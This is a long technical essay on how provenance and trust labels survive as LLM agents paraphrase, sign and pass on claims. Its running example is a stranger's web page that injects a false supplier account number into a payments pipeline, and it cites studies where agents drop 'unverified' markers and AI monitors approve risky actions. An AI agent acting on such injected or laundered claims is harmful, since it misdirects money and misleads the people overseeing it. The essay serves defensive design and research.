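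*Semantic laundering* happens when a proposition with weak warrant passes through a boundary, such as a tool call, and comes out with strong warrant although no step increased it. This definition contradicts itself if read literally, but it makes sense if the weak warrant is the support the proposition actually has and the strong warrant is the status the software assigns to it.

For example, an agent asks a "risk expert" tool about a task, and the tool returns "High risk". The tool is another language model and has observed nothing, but the agent's software records every tool result as an observation, so the agent treats the model's guess as observed data.

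A payments agent can also launder claims at a signature check, by marking every sentence with a valid signature as established fact. Verification does give the agent a new observation, that the holder of the research agent's key signed the sentence. This supports "the research agent sent this", but it does not by itself support "Acme's account is 4471", which also depends on how reliable the research agent is about account numbers.

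Romanchuk and Bondar go further with a "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing". It has three assumptions:

- The software treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable propositions.
- It accepts tool results as observations, whatever kind of tool produced them.
- It gives each proposition a status, which determines whether the agent may assert it outright, assert it conditionally or must refuse, and text from language models may influence that status.

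An agent generates a proposition p₁ and passes it to a tool that contains another language model. The tool returns p₂, which the software accepts as an observation and uses to decide the status of p₁. This is called circular justification, because one model's output has helped to justify another's.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. The problem occurs as soon as the software counts a language model's output as an observation, and the proof only traces it through one example. The example does not show that circularity is inevitable. Under the third assumption, generated text *may* influence a proposition's status, but the proof requires that it does. A system could satisfy all three assumptions and have no tool that contains a language model. The theorem is better read as a claim that nothing in such a system prevents circular justification.

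The proof also treats two language models as one process. If the second model has read Acme's notice and the first has not, the second model's agreement may add new information, just as two witnesses can corroborate each other even though both are human.

Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that their result depends on its assumptions, which they say describe the dominant design in current agent frameworks. They support this claim with a few frameworks and sample code, not a survey or an experiment. The practical warning still holds despite these objections. Hu (2026) later found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that summaries and memory notes often keep a claim of authorisation but leave out the fact that nobody verified it.

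Their remedy is to label tools by what they do. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report on the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform observations in a fixed way. Generators, including language models, produce propositions that must never count as observations.

This would help with the risk expert but not with Acme. A search tool that returns the stranger's page is arguably a good observer, since it correctly shows what the page contains. The research agent's sentence is the output of a generator, so it gets weak warrant in history two, but also in history one, where Acme really did send a notice.

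### When the origin matters

Knowing where a claim came from is different from having good reason to believe it. Suppose the payments agent phones Acme on a number it has used for years, and Acme confirms account 4471. The payments agent then has good reason to believe the sentence, even if it never learns what the research agent read. It could also know for certain that the sentence came from Acme's notice, but the notice could contain a typing error.

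If the receiver can check a claim independently, it usually doesn't need to know where the claim came from. A mathematical proof is just as valid if it comes from an anonymous web page. Kwon tested a case in which an agent's memory wrongly listed a user as an administrator. When the agent could also consult a correct staff directory, all three models tested made the right decision every time. The directory was correct by design, so the test does not show what happens when both sources are wrong.

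An agent can sometimes act on permission alone. If the manager has authority over where the company sends its money and approves a payment of $500 to account 4471, the payments agent can make that payment without knowing who suggested the account. In Louck's design, an approval covers one exact action, including the recipient and the amount, and works only once. The design also accepts confirmation from at least two independent trusted parties, such as an internal registry and a bank, in place of an approval. But a manager who relies on the research agent's summary can still approve a payment to the stranger.

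The origin matters most when the receiver cannot check the claim and has no reason to believe it apart from who made it. It also matters when the claim is about what someone said. "Acme agreed to a 10% discount" is true only if Acme agreed, and evidence that the discount is reasonable cannot show that it did.

Receivers also need to know where a claim came from to count evidence correctly. If three agents each report account 4471 after reading the stranger's page, the payments agent has only one source, though it may count three. If Acme later announces that a notice was wrong, the company has to find every message that relied on that notice.

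A source can also influence which true things an agent reports. The stranger might use a page to instruct the research agent to mention every late delivery by Acme and none by its competitor. The payments agent could check each sentence and find them all true, but still get a one-sided account because the stranger chose which facts to include.

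## Can an original signature survive editing?

Acme's signature fails on the research agent's sentence because the sentence is a different string from Acme's notice. The research agent could work around this by sending the notice, or an exact quotation from it, along with the sentence. Cryptographers have also designed signatures that stay valid after certain changes to the text. Both methods work only where a program can check how the new text relates to the old.

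### Attaching the original

The simplest method is to send Acme's signed notice with the paraphrase. If the notice is long, the research agent can send the notice's hash instead, and anyone who later obtains the notice can confirm that it matches. When each message contains the hash of the one before it, nobody can change an earlier message without breaking the link to the next.

JACS, the JSON Agent Communication Standard, is open-source software that adds signatures and links of this kind to A2A. It wraps each message or artifact in a signed JSON file that includes a hash of the content. JACS's *Exchange Signed Artifacts* shows how to link two of these files. Agent A signs its output, and when agent B signs its own, it adds A's signed file to a list called `parent_signatures`. The receiver's software then reports whether B's signature is valid and whether the parents' signatures are. Receivers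 that don't use JACS can ignore the extra fields. The project may need updating, because JACS's *A2A Quickstart* describes Agent Cards in the format of A2A version 0.4.0, not 1.0.

Suppose Acme and both of the company's agents use JACS. In history one, the research agent lists Acme's notice as a parent, and both checks pass. The payments agent then knows that Acme signed the notice and that the research agent cited it, but neither check compares the notice with the sentence. In history two, the research agent could cite a genuine Acme notice about holiday opening hours, and both checks would still pass. It could also list no parents. The agent that signs the message chooses which parents to list, so the list can't show that the agent used nothing else.

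JACS's own documentation, *A2A + Attestation*, similarly says that parent signatures track the movement of an artifact, and that developers should not confuse this with how one claim came from another. JACS has a separate record for that, which names the inputs, the transformation and the output. JACS's *Attestation Verification Results* explains that the software checks this record by comparing hashes. Matching hashes identify the documents on each side of the transformation, but they don't show that the sentence about account 4471 follows from the notice.

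Attaching the original can still prevent the theft if the payments agent relies on the notice rather than the paraphrase. The company could tell the payments agent to change a supplier's account only when it receives a notice signed by the supplier that gives the new number. The stranger cannot forge Acme's signature, so his page would no longer be enough to change the account. For this to work, Acme has to sign its notices, and the company needs Acme's public key and a way to reject outdated notices.

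The notice does not have to take up much of the payments agent's context, because ordinary software can verify the signature and search the text for "4471". But a simple search would also accept "4471 is no longer our account". Acme can avoid this by putting the number in a labelled field, such as `"payment_account": "4471"`, which software can compare directly with the number in the research agent's message.

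### Quoting part of a signed document

An ordinary signature covers a whole document, so the research agent would have to forward all of Acme's notice for a reader to verify one quoted sentence. In *Quotable Signatures for Authenticating Shared Quotes*, Boyar, Erfurth and colleagues (2022) describe a signature from which anyone can extract a valid signature for a quotation without the signer's secret key. They designed it for news articles quoted on social media.

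The method uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many pieces of text into one. Suppose Acme's notice has four sentences, s₁ to s₄, and the second is "Our payment account is now 4471." With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining strings, Acme computes

aᵢ = H(00 ‖ sᵢ) for each sentence,

b₁ = H(01 ‖ a₁ ‖ a₂) and b₂ = H(01 ‖ a₃ ‖ a₄),

root = H(01 ‖ b₁ ‖ b₂),

and signs the root. To quote the second sentence, the research agent sends s₂, the hashes a₁ and b₂, Acme's signature on the root, and the sentence's position in the notice. The payments agent hashes s₂ to get a₂, combines it with a₁ to get b₁, combines that with b₂ to get the root, and verifies the signature. It never sees the other three sentences. The prefixes 00 and 01 prevent a forgery in which an attacker joins two of the hashes and presents them as if they were a sentence.

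The proof for an unbroken quotation from a document of n pieces (with n greater than 2) needs at most 2⌈log₂ n⌉ − 2 hashes, so a quotation from a document of 1,000 sentences needs no more than 18.

The signer has to decide how finely to divide the text. If Acme made every word a separate piece, someone could quote "Our account is not 4471" without the "not". The signature records each word's position, so the payments agent could detect the gap if it checked. Boyar and colleagues suggest that publishers could forbid quotations with gaps, or partial quotations of sentences that contain words like "not". *Computing on Authenticated Data*, by Ahn, Boneh and colleagues, presents a scheme that allows only unbroken quotations, so nobody can use it to turn "I do not like fish" into "I like fish". An unbroken quotation can still mislead, as when someone quotes only "our account is 4471" from "It is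 false that our account is 4471".

### Removing and replacing text

*Redactable signatures* let anyone delete parts of a signed document and keep a valid signature on the rest. For example, if Acme signed a contract, the research agent could remove the prices before passing it on. The receiver would learn that Acme signed a document containing the remaining text, but would learn nothing about the prices.

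Quoting a passage is much like deleting everything else, but schemes for quoting and redacting have different aims. Redactable signatures protect the privacy of the deleted text, and many also hide where the deletions were. Boyar and colleagues consider this harmful for quotations, since readers should be able to tell whether a quotation has gaps. The scheme by Ahn and colleagues hides even more, because it requires a signature on a quotation to look exactly like a fresh signature from the original signer, even to someone who has the full document. If the payments agent received a quotation signed this way, it could verify that the words came from text signed with Acme's key, but not whether Acme had written them as a separate message or as part of a longer one.

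*Sanitizable Signatures* (Ateniese, Chou and colleagues, 2005) introduced the signatures of that name, which allow replacement as well as deletion. The signer marks certain blocks as editable and names one party, the censor, who may change them. The censor can then produce a valid signature on the edited document without contacting the signer. In one of the paper's examples, a company signs an advertisement once, and a database administrator inserts each subscriber's name.

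Acme could likewise sign "Dear customer, our payment account is now 4471" and let a distributor replace "customer" with a name. The receiver would learn that Acme wrote the fixed part, but no outsider could tell whether Acme or the distributor wrote the name. In a dispute, Acme could prove that the distributor had made the change. In the construction by Ateniese and colleagues, outsiders can see which blocks the distributor could have edited.

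To let the research agent paraphrase, Acme would have to make the whole sentence editable and name the research agent as censor. This would in effect give the research agent authority to speak for Acme, because the agent could write anything there, including the account number from the stranger's page, and the result would carry Acme's valid signature.

### Calculating with signed data

*Homomorphic signatures* cover the results of calculations on signed data. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, a database holds individually signed salaries. The operator, who doesn't have the signing key, can publish the average with a valid signature derived from the originals. The receiver learns that the average is correct for the signed salaries, but nothing more about any individual salary. *Homomorphic Signature Schemes* (Traverso, Demirel and Buchmann, 2015) surveys schemes for sums, polynomials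 and, in the fully homomorphic case, much more general functions.

*Proof-carrying data* extends this idea to several parties who each run their own programs. Chiesa and Tromer, in *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards*, explain it with two people:

1. Alice has an input x and spends a long time computing y = F(x). She publishes y with a short proof that she computed it correctly.
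2. Bob finds y on her web page and computes z = G(y). He uses Alice's proof and the record of his own calculation to make a new proof that z = G(F(x)).
3. Anyone can check Bob's proof without repeating either calculation. The proof hardly grows with the amount of work that Alice did.

The system's designer can require more than correct arithmetic by choosing a *compliance predicate* C. C is a polynomial-time program that takes the inputs, code and outputs of one step and returns 1 if the step follows the rules. A valid proof shows that its maker knew a history that ends in the given output and follows the rules at every step.

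Chiesa and Tromer suggest using this to keep secrets out of published results. Every outside input would need a signature marking it as "non-secret", and every later step would have to run a prescribed program. A company could adapt this rule to accept only inputs signed by its suppliers. The research agent could then not use the stranger's page in any step covered by the proof.

This comes closer than a hash-linked chain to showing that nothing else was used, but the proof covers only a calculation, not everything its author knew. An agent could follow the stranger's instruction to mention Acme's late deliveries but not its competitor's. It could run the approved program on signed records of Acme's late deliveries and prove that each report was computed from them, but the proofs would not show why it chose those records.

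The original construction also needed a trusted device, such as a smartcard, to sign data for the people making proofs. *Proof-Carrying Data without Succinct Arguments* (Bünz, Chiesa and colleagues, 2020) describes later constructions that rely on other kinds of cryptographic proof. If the approved program is a language model, the company needs a proof that the model ran on particular inputs. A later section discusses such proofs.

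### Why paraphrase does not fit

Ahn and colleagues describe quotation, redaction and signed arithmetic in a single framework. They define a predicate P(M, m′), which equals 1 if someone may derive the message m′ from the set of signed messages M. For quotation, P equals 1 if m′ appears in the original message m. If P allows only m′ = m, the result is an ordinary signature. A scheme is secure if an attacker cannot produce a valid signature on any message that P does not allow.

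A signature for paraphrases would need a P that equals 1 when two texts mean the same thing, and there is no agreed test for that. Suppose Acme's notice reads "From 1 March, our payment account for euro invoices is 4471", and the research agent writes "Acme's payment account is now 4471", leaving out the date and the currency. The omissions are harmless if the company is paying a euro invoice in April, but they could send a dollar payment to the wrong account. Whether the sentence is a fair paraphrase depends on how the receiver intends to use it, which neither text states.

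Ahn and colleagues say that for some predicates it may be hard to tell whether an attacker has won the forgery game. Paraphrase is an extreme case of this. If two careful readers disagree about whether a sentence preserves Acme's meaning, they also disagree about whether a signature on it is a forgery, so it is unclear what a security proof would show.

A looser rule that accepts texts with *nearly* the same meaning creates another problem, because the framework allows repeated changes. Consider this sequence:

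- Acme's payment account is now 4471.
- Payments to Acme now go to 4471.
- Send payments for Acme to 4471.
- Send Acme's outstanding payments to 4471.

Each step is small, but Acme began with a statement about its account and ended up with its signature on an instruction to pay.

Acme could avoid the question by signing a list of acceptable wordings in advance and letting the research agent choose one. Ahn and colleagues describe a general method of this kind, in which the signer separately signs every message that the rule allows. This might be useful for routine notices, but the agent could use only Acme's wordings, and the list would not include a summary that combined Acme's notice with nine other documents.

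### Using a language model as the judge

A developer could make the test precise by defining P(m, m′) = 1 if a particular language model, with fixed settings, answers "yes" when asked whether m′ means the same as m. A program can compute this, so in principle proof-carrying data could enforce it. But the proof would show only that the model answered "yes", and it would still be valid if the model wrongly accepted a sentence that changed the account number.

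Attackers can also look for such mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly accepts one in 1,000 false paraphrases, and its mistakes on different wordings are independent. An attacker who can run the same model could try 1,000 wordings and would have a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of finding at least one that passes, which he could then submit. An error rate that would be excellent for most purposes therefore gives very weak protection against forgery.

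Even a judge that compared meanings perfectly could show only that a signed source supports a sentence, not where the sentence came from. If the research agent's sentence matched the meaning of a notice Acme had signed, the payments agent could safely attribute the claim to Acme, even if the research agent had copied it from somewhere else.

### How email handles edited messages

Email has had a version of this problem for years. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sender's mail system signs a hash of the message body and selected headers, and publishes its public key in the domain name system. A mailing list may then add a footer or put its own name in the subject line before sending the message to subscribers. These changes make the original signature fail even though everyone involved is honest. Herr (2026) notes in *DKIM2 Best Practices* that existing email authentication falls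 short mostly when messages pass through forwarders and mailing lists.

With Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), the mailing list's server checks the author's signature before editing the message, records the result, and signs both the record and the edited message. The final receiver can no longer verify the author's signature itself, so it has to decide whether to trust the server's report. That report is like the research agent's signed statement "I read this in a notice from Acme". ARC can work well for email because a receiver may know from experience that a certain mailing list is reliable.

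DKIM2, the proposed successor to DKIM, reduces the need for this trust by recording edits so that receivers can reverse them. In the current draft, Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, require a server that changes a message to attach a "recipe" for recreating the previous version. Suppose an author sends a message of five lines and a mailing list adds a two-line footer. The list's recipe for the body would be

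`{"b":[{"c":[1,5]}]}`

which tells the receiver to copy lines 1 to 5 and drop the rest. If the list had also replaced the third line, the recipe would have to contain the old one:

`{"b":[{"c":[1,2]},{"d":["Old third line"]},{"c":[4,5]}]}`

The receiver rebuilds the author's version, hashes it, and compares the result with the hash that the author's system signed. A match shows exactly what the author wrote and what the list changed.

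The draft, version 09 of 1 November 2026, is still in development, but an IETF working group has adopted it and intends it to become a standard. The recipes for message bodies have also drawn objections. IETF's *DKIM2 Deployment Profile* (2026), a separate draft from April, argues that DKIM2 can deal with the main threats just by tying each signature to the sending and receiving addresses.

Recipes work best for small changes. *A method for describing changes made to an email* (Gondwana, 2025), an earlier draft of the idea, describes their main expected use as removing added material, not reversing large, complex edits. A recipe can reverse a deletion only by carrying the deleted text. The current draft therefore lets a server set the body recipe to `null` to declare that nobody can recreate the previous body. The receiver may still accept the message if it trusts that server, for instance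 because it has a contract with the company that runs the server.

A paraphrase usually belongs in this last category. When a mailing list adds a footer, the author's words are still there, and the recipe only has to list the lines they occupy. The research agent's sentence does not contain the words of Acme's notice and could equally have come from the stranger's page, so no procedure can recover the right original from the sentence alone. The agent could write a recipe that replaces its sentence with the full text of the notice. The receiver could then verify Acme's signature, but only because the agent had sent the notice, and the receiver would still have to read it to check whether the paraphrase was accurate.

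## Can a provenance label travel with rewritten text?

Instead of sending Acme's whole notice, the research agent could send its sentence with a *provenance label*, which is structured data that states a text's sources or how far to trust them. In history two, a correct label might look like this:

```
{
  "claim": "Acme's payment account is now 4471",
  "sources": ["supplier-news.example/acme"],
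  "status": "unverified",
  "written_by": "research-agent"
}
```

In history one, `sources` would contain the address of Acme's notice. The sentence is the same in both histories but the labels differ, so a payments agent that received a correct label could tell the histories apart. A label doesn't depend on exact wording, so an agent that rewrites a text can copy the label to the new version.

It is hard to keep a provenance label correct as agents paraphrase the text, merge it with other text and save it to memory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing evidence through agents, describes reliable labels for individual claims in long agent runs as an open problem.

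### MCP's proposed labels for tool results

MCP already lets a tool's author add *annotations* to its definition, consisting of a display name and four yes-or-no hints. The hints cover whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes may destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool reaches the outside world. The author of a web search tool would set the last hint, `openWorldHint`, to true to warn the client that the results may contain untrusted text. But the hint applies to the whole tool, so it is the same whether the search returns Acme's notice or the stranger's page.

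SEP-1913 would put labels on the data that a tool returns. (A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is a formal proposal to change MCP.) Its authors work at GitHub and OpenAI. The developer gyorgy, in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, lists four of its fields:

- `sensitiveHint`, which is low, medium or high
- `privateHint`, for private data
- `maliciousActivityHint`, for signs of an attack
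- `attribution`, for where the data came from

The server that returns the data fills in these fields. The agent's software could then enforce rules such as "do not send private data to a tool that reaches the outside world". For the Acme message, `attribution` matters most, because the account number isn't secret and a server would set `maliciousActivityHint` only if it had detected something wrong with the stranger's page.

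The proposal also has rules for combining labels, which Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, summarises. Sensitivity can rise within a session but never fall, a yes-or-no hint stays true once any result has set it, and attribution accumulates. If result i has sensitivity sᵢ, hint bᵢ and a set of attributions Aᵢ, the label after n results is

s = max(s₁, …, sₙ), b = b₁ or … or bₙ, A = A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ.

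The label doesn't depend on what the agent writes, so a paraphrase can't remove a source as long as the client's software calculates and attaches the label. But the label covers everything the agent read. If the research agent read both Acme's notice and the stranger's page, A contains both, whichever one the sentence came from. Once the agent had read 40 pages, every message it sent would list 40 sources.

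The rules also refer to a session, but MCP no longer provides one. The project's list of proposals from late November 2026 (Model Context Protocol) includes two final changes that make the protocol stateless and sessionless. The client would have to keep the running label itself and decide when to start a new one. If it started a new one each morning, a note in the agent's memory could lose its sources overnight unless the client had saved them with the note.

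SEP-1913 is not part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The proposal was a draft in March 2026, and by late November the project had not accepted it or made it final. MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, still lists as an open question whether tool responses should have annotations at all. According to MCP's *SEP Guidelines*, the maintainers can accept a proposal only after someone has built a working prototype, and they shelve one that goes 180 days without a sponsor.

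Even if they accept it, the labels will be only as trustworthy as the servers that write them. When the first annotations were under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it can't trust. As a compromise, the project called every annotation a hint and required clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers.

A March 2026 Model Context Protocol post distinguishes hints from contracts. Hints inform decisions and are still useful if some servers supply incorrect ones. A protection that works only when the annotation is true needs a contract, which belongs in the authorisation system, the connection or the software that runs the tools. An auditor who uses `attribution` to choose which documents to read first treats it as a hint, while a payments agent that sends money to account 4471 because `attribution` names Acme treats it as a contract.

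### W3C PROV

SEP-1913 would list sources without recording how the agent used them. PROV, an older standard from the web standards body W3C, can record both. *PROV-DM* defines its data model, which can describe provenance in any field. Documents and other things are *entities*, and relations connect them.

The general relation between an entity and its source is *derivation*. As LinkML's *Class: Derivation* sets out, it covers transforming one entity into another, updating one, or building a new one from it. Derivation has three special cases:

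- A *quotation* repeats some or all of an entity.
- A *revision* is a revised version of an original.
- A *primary source* comes from someone with direct experience and knowledge of the topic at the time.

In PROV's notation, the research agent's message in history one has the record

`wasDerivedFrom(message, notice)`

and an exact quotation from the notice would have

`wasDerivedFrom(quote, notice, [prov:type='prov:Quotation'])`

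Whoever keeps the record writes these lines. A text with several sources gets one line for each, and an agent that rewrites the text adds a line linking the new version to the old one. A reader can follow the lines back to the first source if nobody along the way left one out.

A paraphrase usually gets only the general relation, `wasDerivedFrom`, because it is not a quotation. During the design of PROV in 2011, Simon Miles complained that this relation seemed to convey so little that calling quotation a special case of it conveyed nothing. He was answering a colleague who valued the relation as a signal of intent and as a base for more precise relations. Miles has a point about the Acme message, because `wasDerivedFrom(message, notice)` would be just as true if the research agent had copied the account number wrongly.

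"Primary source" is more informative, since Acme's notice is a primary source on Acme's account and a stranger's page is not. But according to the definition in Zazuko's copy of the PROV vocabulary, people may disagree about what counts as primary, and the choice is left to the conventions of each field. A research agent that mistook the stranger's page for a notice from Acme would record it as a primary source too.

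### C2PA manifests

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to images, video and other files. Software called a claim generator writes statements about a file (assertions), bundles them into a claim and signs it with the signer's credential. The assertions, claim and signature together form a *manifest*. If someone makes a file from older ones, as in a collage of two photographs, the manifest can list the older files as *ingredients* and include their manifests.

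Unlike an image file, a sentence in a chat message has no separate place for a manifest. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes the three methods C2PA 2.4 has for text. A web page can hold the manifest in its HTML code, and structured text such as source code can hold it in a comment or a block at the top. For plain prose, the software converts the manifest into variation selectors, which are invisible characters that normally choose between ways of drawing the character before them. Unicode has 256 of them, so each can stand for one byte. A 5,000-byte manifest would add 5,000 invisible characters to the six words about Acme's account.

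The C2PA specification recommends embedding a manifest in plain text only where no other method is feasible, according to Docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the guide to a software library for the method. Unicode Consortium's 2026 document *Embedded metadata in plain text* states that the method breaks the Unicode Standard's rules for variation selectors. C2PA also supports keeping the manifest in a separate repository instead.

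The thousands of invisible characters in the original notice are meant to survive copying and pasting, but a language model normally won't reproduce them when it paraphrases the notice. Even if it did, the manifest contains a hash of the original text, which the paraphrase won't match. To record the source, the research agent's software would have to make a new manifest for the sentence and list Acme's notice as an ingredient. What goes on that list depends on the software, as with the parent signatures in JACS.

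### The LLM Delegate Protocol

*LDP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the LLM Delegate Protocol, an alternative to A2A in which every task result carries a provenance record. The record names the agent that produced the result, the version of its model and the format of the message. It also gives a confidence score and the method used to obtain it, and states whether the result was verified. In Prakash's example, an agent reports its own confidence as 0.84 and its result has passed verification.

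These fields describe only the author of a text. LDP has no field for what the agent read and no rule for combining the records of several agents. If another agent rewrites the research agent's sentence, the new record names only the agent that rewrote it.

### Carrying the Acme label through two rewrites

Suppose that in history two the research agent sends its sentence with the correct label, as described at the start of this section. Two more agents then handle the information before it reaches the payments agent.

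The first is a reporting agent that compiles news about suppliers. It also has the company's contract with Acme, which a colleague has verified, and it writes: "Acme's contract runs until June, and its payment account is now 4471." A single label for this sentence would mislead the reader either way. "Verified" would be wrong about the account, and "unverified" would cast doubt on the date. The correct label therefore has an entry for each claim:

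```
[
  {"claim": "Acme's contract runs until June",
   "sources": ["contracts/acme.pdf"],
   "status": "verified"},
  {"claim": "Acme's payment account is now 4471",
   "sources": ["supplier-news.example/acme"],
   "status": "unverified"}
]
```

The second is a memory agent that shortens the report to "Pay Acme at 4471 until June." This is now one instruction that depends on both claims, so its label should combine both sources and take the weaker status:

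```
{
  "claim": "Pay Acme at 4471 until June",
  "sources": ["contracts/acme.pdf", "supplier-news.example/acme"],
  "status": "unverified"
}
```

The memory agent had to infer this label rather than copy it, by working out that the instruction depends on both claims and that one weak claim makes the whole instruction unverified.

If the memory software stores only text, it drops the label, and the payments agent receives the instruction without it. The memory agent might also turn the label into prose and write "Pay Acme at 4471 until June. Some supplier details are unverified." This keeps the warning but no longer ties it to a specific claim, so the payments agent can't tell whether it concerns the account, the date or another supplier.

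The most dangerous mistake is a label that is complete but wrong, because nothing in its form suggests an error. If the memory agent keeps only the first entry's source and status, the payments agent receives an instruction to pay account 4471 that is marked "verified" and lists the company's own contract as its source.

A receiver can protect itself against missing labels by assuming the worst. Under MCP, a client should assume that a tool without annotations may destroy data and reach the outside world. But this works poorly when most labels are missing. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 MCP tools, or about 18%. A client that followed the rule would treat the other 82% as dangerous, and clients differ in how strictly they follow it. A payments agent that rejected every unlabelled message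 would face the same pressure to make exceptions.

### How often do agents keep a label?

Hu measured how often labels are dropped or weakened, using a very simple one. The input was a claim that some action was authorised, with a note that an agent had asserted this and that it was "(UNVERIFIED)". Language models then summarised the input or compressed it into a memory note. Hu audited 60 summaries and 250 notes. Two AI judges, which did not receive the name of the model behind each output, sorted the outputs into four groups:

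- *Preserved*: the output still connects the unverified status to the claim.
- *Weakened*: the output only attributes the claim to someone or mildly suggests confirming it.
- *Lost*: the output presents the authorisation as a fact.
- *No authorisation*: the output leaves out the claim itself.

The summarisers lost the status in 10–13% of outputs. The memory compressors lost it more often, from 36% for the best of five models to 90% for the worst. One output read "Reset the CEO's password and send the new password, as per authorization." No attacker was involved. The memory models had only 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

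Some models expressed the warning "unverified" in other words, so counting how often the word disappeared would have exaggerated the problem. Other summaries kept a warning but left unclear what still needed verification. For example, some stated that an action "is authorized and within policy" and then added "Verification not available". AI monitors that judged actions from such degraded summaries were often much more willing to approve risky actions.

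Hu concludes that agents should carry the status as structured data attached to each claim, but did not build such a system. Cao and Dou (2026) tested one in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They took claims from a fact-checking dataset that the available evidence could neither support nor refute, and passed each claim through five agents in a row. Each agent had to write a short summary for the next. The agents received only text in one condition, and in the other they received and returned a JSON record with the claim and its support status, source, evidence and history.

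An output counted as having preserved its provenance only if it passed five checks:

1. The output is valid JSON and contains a claim.
2. The support status matches the one that the agent received.
3. The source matches too.
4. The evidence is intact.
5. The history and the count of handovers are correct for that stage.

Cao and Dou ran this in two ways. One used the same model at all five stages, with results averaged over five small models, and the other used a different model at each stage. The table shows the share of outputs that passed all five checks.

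| Stage | Same model throughout | Five different models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 100.0% (Qwen) |
| 2 | 84.3% | 100.0% (Gemma) |
| 3 | 91.9% | 99.7% (Llama) |
| 4 | 93.6% | 64.6% (Mistral) |
| 5 | 91.5% | 99.9% (Granite) |

The 99.9% at the end of the mixed chain measures only the last stage. Each score compares an agent's output with the record that agent received, not with the original, so an agent that faithfully copies a damaged record still passes. A record survives the whole chain only if it passes at every stage. In the mixed chain, nearly all the failures happened at stage four, so about 64% of records passed throughout. In the same-model chains, the share could be between 52% and 84%, depending on how often failures at different stages affected the same records.

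Claims changed much less when they came with records. In an automatic test of meaning, 97% of claims in the same-model chains were still equivalent to the original after five stages, compared with 63% in the text-only condition. In the mixed chain, the figures were 96% and 31%. The provenance information may not have caused this difference. Agents with records had to return the claim in its own field, which may have encouraged them to copy it instead of rewriting. Cao and Dou did not test the parts of the record separately.

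If so, the experiment mostly measured whether agents can copy a label along with a sentence that hardly changes. This is easier than the memory agent's job in the Acme example. None of the agents had to merge two claims with different sources and decide which status the merged claim should have.

### When the label is wrong

A false label can be worse than none if the receiver believes it. Prakash tested this on 15 tasks in which a model combined the opinions of three agents. The opinions came with accurate records, no records, or "noisy" records, in which one agent's confidence was falsely set to 0.99 and its output marked as verified. An AI judge rated the combined answers out of ten, and they averaged 7.65 with accurate records, 7.85 with none and 6.85 with noisy ones.

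Accurate records therefore brought no measurable benefit, and noisy, misleading ones appeared to do harm. The harm is plausible but uncertain because the scores varied widely. If we treat the conditions as independent samples, the gap of 1.0 between noisy records and no records is only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

Prakash argues for including fields that show whether anyone verified the output, so that receivers don't have to rely on an agent's confidence in itself. But the noisy records already had those fields, and the fields contained false information. A verification field helps only if the receiver has reason to trust whoever filled it in.

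Ordinary software can prevent some false labels. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system for summarising several documents, in which a language model splits each document into claims and copies out the passage that supports each one. Software then searches the document for that passage, records its location, and drops the claim if it can't find a close match. The system doesn't rely on the model for locations because models often miscount positions or invent passages. This prevents a label from pointing to a passage that doesn't exist, but the system still has to check separately whether the passage supports the claim. In history two, the system would correctly locate the account number on the stranger's page, but it would not determine whether the page was reliable.

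### Signing a label

The research agent can sign its sentence and label together, so the payments agent can detect whether anyone has edited the label or moved it to another sentence. C2PA manifests offer similar protection because the signed claim is tied to a hash of the content. An attacker could still remove both the label and the signature, so the payments agent would also have to reject messages without them.

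Like the signature on a source field, the signature on a provenance label shows who asserted the label, but not whether it is true. When the reporting agent rewrites the sentence, the new text needs a new label and a new signature.

Signed labels are more useful if each agent keeps the ones it received. After a payment to the stranger, the company could compare them in order. The research and reporting agents' labels both list account 4471 as "unverified", but the memory agent's label lists it as "verified", so the company knows which agent to fix. The comparison would not work if the research agent had named Acme as its source at the start, because all the later labels would agree with the first. The company would then have to find out in some other way what the research agent had read.

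## Can the software around the model record every source it read?

The research agent can mislabel its own sources, so the software that runs it is better suited to write the label. A language model reads only what this software puts in its context, so the software can label each text as it arrives and then calculate the label of the agent's message from those labels. Because the model never writes the label, a prompt injection can't make it write a false one.

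### Taint tracking

*Taint tracking* means marking data from untrusted sources and passing the mark to everything computed from it. Security engineers have long used it on ordinary programs, whose code shows where data goes. If a line of code sets `total = price + tax`, then `total` depends only on `price` and `tax`. A language model has no lines like this to show which parts of its context it used. Any word in the context might affect any word it writes, so the cautious rule is that an output carries the marks of everything in the context.

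Suppose there are two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and write ⊔ for combining them. Then T ⊔ T = T, and any combination that includes a U gives U. If the context contains texts c₁ to cₙ, and ℓ(c) is the label of text c, the output has the label

ℓ(output) = ℓ(c₁) ⊔ ℓ(c₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(cₙ).

The proposed MCP labels accumulate in much the same way, but the servers that supply the data write them, whereas here the company's own software does.

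### FIDES on the Acme example

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule in FIDES, a system for controlling what agents do with outside data. The paper begins with a simple version in which the agent sees everything its tools return. Suppose the research agent reads Acme's notice and the stranger's page. The company marks staff requests and validly signed supplier notices as T, and web pages as U.

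1. An employee asks the agent to check Acme's payment details and report any change to the payments agent. The request is T, so the context is T.
2. The agent calls a tool that returns Acme's notice. The notice is T, and the context stays T.
3. The agent searches the web and gets the stranger's page, which is U. The context becomes T ⊔ U = U.
4. The model writes "Acme's payment account is now 4471" and asks to send it. The request and the sentence both take the label of the context, U.
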